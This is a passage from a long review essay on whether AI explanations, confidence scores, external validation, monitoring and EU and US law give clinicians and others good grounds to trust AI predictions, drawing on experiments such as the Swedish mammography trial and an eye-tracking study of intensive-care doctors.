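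The result doesn't contradict the re-analysis, because the kind of feedback differed. In most of the earlier studies, people learned the correct answer after every case. Whether a patient recovers is much less informative, since patients may recover without the drug or fail to recover with it. Berger and colleagues expect noisy or delayed feedback to hinder learning, and feedback in hospitals is mostly of that kind. A biopsy may show whether a tumour was malignant, but a patient who recovers after antibiotics may never have had pneumonia. Doctors are therefore unlikely to learn when to distrust a program just by seeing how their patients fare, and someone has to collect the outcomes and compare the right groups.

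### Car prices and health proposals

Two experiments outside medicine help show what explanations do when people have no feedback. In the first, *Unveiling the hidden layer* by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They could change their answer after seeing an AI's advice, and about half also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind the advice. The AI was normally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered its input so that half its advice was wrong.

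On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from right to wrong. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, transparency was associated with fewer of those switches. Transparency therefore seemed to help people think about the advice while also making them more willing to defer to it.

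That account depends on a questionnaire filled in after the task. The researchers randomly assigned the charts but not the feeling of transparency, which may have resulted from following the advice. The correlation between seeing a chart and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The experiment suggests how an explanation might increase overreliance, but it doesn't show that these charts did.

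The second experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), used written reasons. In it, 228 people screened 48 proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals were real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, and 72 of the screeners were experts. Some screeners worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its reasons.

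The consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* recounts that GPT-4's recommendations alone brought screeners' decisions closer to those of a four-expert panel, but that adding reasons removed the improvement. Screeners who saw the recommendations agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time, with or without reasons, compared with 54 per cent for those working alone. The reasons mainly changed which mistakes screeners made. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, its reasons made them more willing to reject, so they let through fewer weak proposals but also turned down more that the panel wanted to keep. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as finding that explanations failed to improve decisions "despite inducing higher compliance".

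The panel's opinion isn't the same as a proposal's eventual success, and four experts can be wrong about an unusual idea. But the same pattern would matter in medicine, where the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If written reasons made radiologists more likely to dismiss a shadow as harmless, more cancers could go undetected with little change in overall accuracy.

### When checking is easier than solving

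Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which people performed better and reported less mental effort when they saw which features mattered than when they saw counterfactuals. But showing the important features has brought little or no benefit in rapid classification tasks, and counterfactuals may suit someone trying to learn how a system behaves. Differences in fit would explain these mixed results, but researchers can't easily test the idea unless they decide how well an explanation suits a task before they see whether it helped.

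Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but if a program answers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argued that most explanations don't make this kind of check possible.

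In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for being right. So overreliance may partly reflect a choice about whether checking the advice is worth the effort, and better explanations can change that choice.

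A simple calculation shows what this means for a doctor. Checking an explanation is worth her time if

time to check < chance the program is wrong × chance the check reveals it × time she would give to prevent the error

Suppose the program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a doctor would give two hours to prevent one wrong diagnosis. If checking the explanations reveals half of the errors, it is worth up to three minutes per case. If it reveals one error in 20, it is worth only 18 seconds, and she would be sensible to ignore the explanations. If she can read the film herself in less time than the check takes, she should do that instead.

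The second factor is easy to overlook because a person can check a reason without checking the answer. The lay people judging moles, for example, could see at a glance that a mole was lopsided even when it was harmless. If wrong predictions pass a check about as often as right ones, passing it gives no reason to trust the prediction, however easy the check is. According to Columbia DBMI, Orson Xu thinks experienced physicians use explanations differently from lay people, which would make sense if physicians know which findings separate one disease from another.

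With that addition, the account fits many of the results. Annotations on brain scans helped doctors find blood they could then see. A SHAP chart shows that mileage lowered the estimate for a car, but not whether the estimate is right. Nobody screening a health proposal can quickly confirm that it would fail in practice. The fit is only suggestive, though, because it comes from sorting the experiments after their results were known. A proper test in medicine would measure how long doctors take to confirm each explanation and how often their checks catch an error before comparing decisions made with and without the explanation.

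On this account, explanations of forecasts are also unlikely to help, because a doctor can check only whether the stated reasons sound sensible. She would have to learn from outcomes instead, which come months later and have often been changed by treatment.

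## What clinicians say they trust, and what they look at

Clinicians ask for explanations much more consistently than explanations help them in experiments. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed clinicians about the explanations they want, and one group filmed where doctors looked while choosing a treatment. These methods don't show that a prediction deserved trust, but they help separate the reasons doctors want explanations.

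### Surveys

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people they describe as physicians, although about five were medical students and only about four specialised in radiology. Of the 33, 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. With so few people, the true share among similar doctors could be from about 73 to 95 per cent, still a large majority.

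The participants then rated nine ways of presenting an AI diagnosis of a chest X-ray on four scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for five of the nine.

| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
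| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps scored lower than no explanation on every scale except completeness. Doctors who want explanations in general may therefore not want the kind researchers most often produce.

Each participant also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps, but even with their favourite display, the box and report, 32 per cent of their diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent partly false. Each display had only one incorrect AI diagnosis, so a single difficult film could change the ranking. The survey shows that people who want explanations may also accept false diagnoses that come with them, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused this.

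Surveys often ask people to judge how an explanation affected them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have used, such as "Does the explanation provided add toward your trust of model predictions?" A doctor can truthfully answer yes after reading a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction, and the researchers will count her answer in favour of the explanation.

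Some surveys ask people about explanations without showing them one. For *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency* (2026), 30 students, 17 of them in medicine, rated general statements without seeing a working system. Seventeen of the 30 gave the highest score to the statement that they trust AI more with explanations, and the paper treats this as confirmation that explainability is key to trust. This is evidence of what the students expect, but they might react differently to an actual explanation, such as a coloured patch on an X-ray.

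### What the 0.63 means

A better way to find out what affects trust is to vary the description of a system and see how people's ratings change. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals each rated 16 clinical scenarios that varied in eight ways. Three concerned outcomes: the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five were the familiarity of the interface, explainability, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation.

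A linear mixed model then estimated the separate effect of each attribute. In simplified form,

rating = person's own baseline + β₁ × familiarity + β₂ × team agreement + β₃ × explainability + β₄ × accuracy + … + error

The baseline accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others regardless of the scenario. Each β is the average change in the rating when one attribute goes up by one step and the others stay the same. It was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team agreement, 0.63 for explainability and 0.10 for stated accuracy, so explainability raised ratings about six times as much as stated accuracy did.

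That ratio depends on how far apart the levels compared in the scenarios were. Suppose trust rises by 0.02 for every percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy would then have a coefficient of 0.10 if the scenarios compared 90 with 95 per cent, but 0.70 if they compared 60 with 95 per cent, which is about the same as the coefficient for a familiar interface. The coefficients describe the differences in these scenarios, and they don't show that doctors care six times as much about explanations as about accuracy.

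Ríos-Díaz also reports that the five attributes unrelated to outcomes made up 80.3 per cent of the total size of the effects. But there were only eight attributes, so these five would have made up 62.5 per cent if all eight had effects of equal size.

Participants in other studies ranked accuracy higher. In the interviews behind *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, health professionals described accuracy and reliability as the core conditions for trust. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals and interviewed six, and found that clinical validation and bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. Most of the participants came from one Spanish region, Navarra, and they had chosen to answer an e-mail, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The American public also put accuracy first, according to *Survey Finds Patients More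 Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026), which describes a study in *JAMA Network Open*.

These results may differ because people don't always know what influences them. Someone who sincerely says that accuracy matters most can still rate a system higher because its screen is familiar. The size of the steps could also explain the difference.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues test whether trust is warranted by checking whether it falls when a model gets worse. The Spanish scenarios come close to that test because they varied the system's stated accuracy, and trust hardly changed. A familiar interface had the largest effect, though it is not evidence that a diagnosis is right. Team agreement may be better evidence, because colleagues who have used a program for a year may know how often it fails. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they are only repeating one another's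 first impressions.

### Ten studies up to 2023

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, searched the literature in March 2023 and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. None of the ten had a low risk of bias, and they ranged in size from two to 295 participants.

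The studies also measured trust in different ways. One measured radiologists' confidence in their own readings, and others measured agreement with a statement or the intention to use a system. In the largest study, physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results easier to explain or understand. Understanding may create trust, but physicians who already like a program may also be more willing to call it understandable.

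Two of the ten studies show why a rise or fall in trust is hard to interpret. In one, 41 clinicians who prescribe chemotherapy were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. In the other, the experiment with 223 physicians, annotated X-rays came with advice that was always correct. The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate but had little or no effect on trust. A hospital that chose its displays by asking doctors how much they trusted them might have kept the explanations in the first study and dropped the annotations in the second.

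Researchers still usually measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-report.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe interviews in which clinicians admitted skipping explanations or using them only to confirm what they already thought. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) could observe part of this directly in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. They asked 19 intensive-care doctors in London to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses and worked in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter.

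The doctor first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The explanations described how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

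The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest increase, so the doctors may have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice was unsafe.

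To measure whether looking went with a change in treatment, the researchers used the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chose 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the recommendation's influence would be 50/200, or 0.25. The doctors rejected unsafe advice significantly more often than safe advice. But how far they moved towards the advice was not strongly related to how much they looked at the screen, whether the advice was safe or not.

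Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings for each kind of explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. Past cases scored only 1.4, although they drew the most attention relative to their size on the screen. They contained a lot of text, so doctors could have spent longer on them just because they took longer to read.

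For each patient, the doctors saw the same four explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. By the odds formula, such explanations are no evidence either way, so even a doctor who studied them carefully could not have used them to tell whether the dose was safe. The experiment therefore suggests that these doctors recognised dangerous doses mainly from their own knowledge, but because of this weakness in its design, it can't show whether more informative explanations would have helped them.

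More generally, eye-tracking can show that a doctor looked at an explanation, but not whether she understood it, believed it or was thinking about something else. If she didn't look at it, the explanation is very unlikely to have changed her mind.

### Trust left to institutions

Interviews are better for finding out what doctors want to do with information. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They first sorted the answers using the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, then regrouped them into five themes that fitted the material better.

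The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to use and act on an output in their daily work. Their needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but they do show that doctors who ask for transparency may want several different things.

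Some of those requests concern the whole program rather than a single prediction. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes earlier interviews in which pathologists using AI to diagnose prostate cancer wanted to know what data it had been trained on and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. This kind of information can change how a doctor reads every result. One example is that CheXNet's training inflates its scores, which a doctor could not learn from a heatmap.

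Mingels and Penders also found that participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions. As with drugs, this is reasonable only if someone at the institution has checked the system. The clinicians also reported having limited legal and organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. Some experimented with AI systems to develop their own sense of how to use them. This may teach them a lot about the software, but it is a poor way to find errors that occur in one case out of 20.

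Workshops at a European university hospital produced a similar order of priorities. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), 84 per cent of participants called it essential that people can request human review of an automated decision. An explanation of the determining factors, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence came next, at 68 per cent each. The sample was small, so the order is more informative than the exact percentages. Human review protects patients only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the program.

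### Other reasons to want an explanation

According to the summary of clinical experiments in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), nearly all kinds of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice, but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. Doctors may still have good reason to ask for explanations, because they may want them for something other than accuracy.

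Participants in Cadena-Yanez and colleagues' study didn't rank explainability highest as a reason for trust, but they consistently asked for explanations to support their own clinical reasoning. They wanted them in every case, not only when they disagreed with the system. A doctor who has to sign a diagnosis may want to compare her reasoning with the program's explanation even if she rarely changes her mind. She can also say what she considered if she later has to justify the decision.

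Recording an explanation in a patient's notes helps to make someone responsible only if the explanation is faithful. A fluent but invented rationale could make a careless decision look carefully reasoned, and an investigator might then look for the error in the wrong place. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it, so there is little evidence about whether explanations make doctors more answerable for their decisions.

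Explanations may also help people learn. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse thought junior staff needed them more than senior staff, and several clinicians thought they could prompt safety checks. One doctor preferred an explanation because it matched their existing beliefs, while another said they would reconsider their view if an explanation was plausible. The second response is more useful for learning, but only if the explanation is medically correct. Less experienced clinicians, who have the most to learn, are also the least able to notice errors in it. Researchers could test the benefit by giving two groups of trainees a program for several months, with explanations for only one group, then comparing how well they read new films on their own.

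The third use is in talking to patients. Mattioli and Pelillo point out that patients have to decide whether to trust their doctor's reliance on AI, so an explanation that suits a doctor may not suit a patient. A doctor could use a box around a small collection of fluid to show a patient what is wrong and why she recommends draining it, whether or not the box is faithful. But if the patient asks why the program gave its answer, the doctor can honestly point to the box only if it is faithful.

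## Trials, monitoring and regulation: other grounds for trust

A doctor who learns little from a heatmap can still have a good reason to act on a prediction. Researchers may have tested the program in other hospitals, or compared patients' outcomes with and without it. The program may report how reliable it is for similar images, and the hospital may keep checking its results. People who defend trust based on track records rely on such evidence because it doesn't require anyone to know how the network reached its answer. However, each kind of evidence leaves some questions unanswered.

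### Testing at new hospitals

In external validation, researchers test a finished program on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent example. Anindo Saha and colleagues trained a program, PI-CAI-2B, on 18,471 prostate MRI scans to detect cancers serious enough to need a doctor's attention, then tested it on three outside groups.

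| Group | Patients | Setting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Suspected cancer | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening | 0.84 |

These figures are good and fairly similar. A hospital must also choose the score above which it recommends a biopsy, though, and the AUC doesn't depend on that choice. Saha and colleagues tried a threshold meant to keep false alarms low. In the STHLM3-MRI group, the program found about 26 per cent more high-grade cancers than radiologists did, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. The result was better in the IP1-PROSTAGRAM group, even though the AUC was lower. There, the program found about as many cancers as the radiologists and reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19 per cent.

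Saha and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the program on its own patients and keep monitoring it. Their study was also retrospective, so no doctor acted on the program's answers. Doctors who use an accurate program are not necessarily accurate themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 76 per cent with access to it and 74 per cent without.

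### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about an imaging program in use comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

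Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and gave each area its own score. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of the reading. They were also told to recall women with the highest 1 per cent of scores for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

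The table combines these results with the final ones from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
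| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44 per cent less reading and found more cancers. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in these cancers, which it did.

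The higher sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these than the group screened without AI, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings (about 82 versus 93). Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, since many were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, but some might never have harmed the women. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

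The trial supports a way of working as a whole. It tested several changes together, including the scores, the marks, the instructions and the smaller number of readers, so it can't show whether the marks helped. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said her team was still studying how the AI affects radiologists' readings.

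The same kind of support can have a different effect in another setting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AI support lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 81 to 75 per cent and raised their specificity from 67 to 86 per cent. No screening programme has such a high proportion of cancers, so this doesn't contradict the Swedish result, but it suggests that a hospital can't assume it will get the Swedish benefits if it changes which patients its radiologists see.

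The trial also does not show that a particular reading is correct. About 30 per cent of the women whom radiologists recalled in the AI group had cancer. Of the nearly 52,000 they did not recall, fewer than two in 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed before the next screening. This low rate is a good reason for a woman who was not recalled to feel reassured, but it applies equally to all the women in that group, whatever their mammograms looked like.

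### Confidence scores that mean what they say

With a calibrated score for the individual film, the doctor can know the success rate for films with that score, rather than only the rate for all films.

That knowledge may not transfer to another hospital. At the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 per cent of films had the pneumonia label, a CheXNet score of 0.91 corresponded to a chance of about 11 per cent, or odds of 0.12. If films with and without pneumonia looked the same everywhere and only the frequency of the disease differed, the correction would be

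odds at new hospital = odds at old hospital × (disease odds at new hospital / disease odds at old hospital)

At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of films showed pneumonia, so the disease odds were 0.52 instead of 0.012. For the same score, the odds of pneumonia become 0.12 × 0.52 / 0.012, or about 5.2, which is a chance of 84 per cent. The same score can therefore mean that pneumonia is unlikely in one hospital and very likely in another. In practice the films also differ between hospitals, so a hospital has to check calibration on its own patients.

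Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works even if the scores are badly calibrated. The program returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. To set it up, a hospital could take 99 of its own films with confirmed diagnoses and calculate for each

s = 1 − the network's score for the correct label

A large s means the network gave the correct label for that film a low score. The hospital sorts the 99 values and calls the 90th smallest q. For a new film, the program lists every label whose s would be at most q. If q is 0.70, it lists every label with a score of at least 0.30. A film that scores 0.91 for pneumonia gets only "pneumonia", while one that scores 0.55 gets both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

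In general, with n films and an accepted error rate of α, q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the new film and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, and it holds however the network works. Exchangeability makes the new film's s equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted values, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

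Exchangeability fails if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, and the guarantee fails with it. The 90 per cent is also an average over all patients, which can mislead a doctor in two ways:

- If 200 of 1,000 films get both labels, those sets can't be wrong. Any errors must fall among the other 800. If there are 100 errors in total, one in eight of the single-label answers is wrong, although the advertised error rate is one in ten.
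- If only 12 of the 1,000 films show pneumonia, the program could leave the correct label out for all 12 and still reach 90 per cent overall.

The hospital can reduce the problem with rare diseases by calculating a separate q for films with and without pneumonia, but it needs enough confirmed cases of each. It could do the same for bedside films or for patients under forty, but as the groups get narrower, they would eventually contain too few films to calculate a useful q. Conformal prediction therefore makes the reference-class problem precise but doesn't remove it.

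### Passing uncertain films to a doctor

A program can also decide only the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a doctor. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, tested this on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients with respiratory failure. Nine physicians and a program rated the X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, and the researchers combined the physicians' ratings with the program's in several ways.

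| Strategy | Accuracy | Films a physician reads |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100% |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0% |
| Physician first, AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100% |
| AI first, physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 20.8% |
| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 100% |

Letting the AI go first worked because it was a fairly good judge of its own uncertainty. On the films where it was unsure, it was right 59.6 per cent of the time and the physicians 69.8 per cent. The gain over AI alone is therefore

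share passed on × difference in accuracy = 0.208 × 10.2 ≈ 2.1 points

Physicians were unsure about only 5.6 per cent of the films, so they seldom handed one over when they went first.

On the films it kept, the AI was right about 91 per cent of the time. Out of every 100 films overall, it would therefore misread roughly seven that no physician would see. Deferral catches only the mistakes the AI makes with low confidence, but a new kind of patient or an adversarial attack can cause high-confidence mistakes. The experiment also combined existing physician ratings from a single hospital, and physicians who received only the hardest films might read them differently.

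*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations. Using AI to decide which ones needed further reading could have reduced radiologists' work by about 70 per cent, but would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. A health service has to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable, and an explanation of each mammogram wouldn't settle that.

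### Success rates for similar cases

These methods assume that people will make good use of information about reliability. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argue that doctors need to know how an AI performed on earlier cases like the present one. Their evidence is a study of 272 people, whose decisions improved when they were told the AI's accuracy on similar cases but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

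*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the original account of the study. Lay people rather than doctors judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and for each person, participants saw how often the AI had been right about that person's group.

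| Shown to participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They did slightly better than the AI alone, which is unusual. But contrary to the later paper's title, the confidence score worked at least as well as the record on similar cases. The 1.9-point gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases could also be due to chance.

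For half of the AI's mistakes, the researchers deliberately showed a misleadingly high confidence score or success rate on similar cases. Both groups then followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. When the figure beside a wrong prediction was low, they followed the AI less often. The 2026 paper calls the success rate on similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, yet the original analysis found no significant difference between the two groups in those cases. People apparently used the numbers sensibly, so they did well only when the numbers were informative. They also learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors rarely do.

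A second experiment supports this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several displays for AI-assisted visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predicted probabilities found the right answer 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw a language model's explanation. But those who saw probabilities also agreed less often with correct predictions (75.8 against 84.2 per cent), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Showing probabilities may make people more willing to disagree with the AI, which helps only if they disagree when it is wrong.

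### Checking a program after installation

Tests show only how a program performed in the past, so when a hospital's scanners, patients or software change, it needs to check whether the program still works. Doctors may not notice a problem by themselves, because they can recognise an absurd prediction for one patient but can't easily see that an error rate has risen. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis that was already in clinical use when outside researchers measured its AUC at 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

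Monitoring a program's accuracy requires many confirmed diagnoses. If the error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a hospital needs to check about 480 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With ten confirmed diagnoses a week, that takes nearly a year. Monitoring takes longer for rare diseases. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points requires about 250 people with the disease. At the rate in the Swedish trial, a screening programme would need to examine about 31,000 women to include that many cancers.

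The cases with confirmed diagnoses may also be unrepresentative. Women have a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram but not after a normal one, so a hospital learns of false alarms quickly but may not learn of missed cancers for years. To correct for this, it can have radiologists reread a random sample of the films that the program classified as normal. It can also watch for warning signs that don't require a diagnosis, such as a sudden change in the share of films with high scores or a new marker that appears in many heatmaps.

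Doctors' performance needs monitoring too. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, physicians found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent of those they later did without it. The design can't rule out other causes. But if doctors' skills decline, a program that passes its hardest cases to them becomes less safe, even if the program hasn't changed.

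### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes most programs that interpret medical images as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that AI medical devices kept this status in the political agreement on amending the Act. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gave companies more time to comply and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

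Under the delayed schedule in the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of sensitive uses, in Annex III of the Act, will apply from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

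Article 13 of the Act will require manufacturers to tell hospitals how accurate a program is, how they tested it and what could make it less reliable. They must describe its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the program's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. Manufacturers must also help users stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act therefore always requires information about accuracy and testing, but doesn't prescribe a heatmap or any other kind of explanation.

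Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only those based on the systems listed in Annex III. These include programs that decide who gets emergency care first, but not a program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right is therefore narrower than *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) suggests when it presents the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations. Where the right applies, the person can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the organisation doesn't have to describe the network's calculations.

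The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Ankolekar notes that because a doctor usually makes the final decision, the human oversight meant to protect a patient can paradoxically weaken her claim to an explanation.

That protection may be weaker than it looks if the doctor nearly always follows the program. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument about a diagnostic score, although a doctor who examines her and reads the film can more plausibly claim than a lender to have decided independently.

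### Reasons for refusing credit

In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in another credit case, C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

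Credit scoring is also on the European Commission's list of high-risk uses, in *AI Act*, so Article 86 covers it as well.

American lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary says the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see why they matter. If a lender's scoring system counted the age of her car against her, the lender has to say so, but it doesn't have to explain why owners of older cars are worse risks.

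These rules require faithful explanations, but not evidence that the decision was correct. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of an unpaid debt. If she has already repaid it, she can use the explanation to find the record that needs correcting. If she still owes it, she knows what to change before she applies again. But she can't learn from the explanation whether people with her record usually repay their loans, which she would need to know to judge the prediction. To find that out, someone has to compare the lender's predictions with what borrowers later did.

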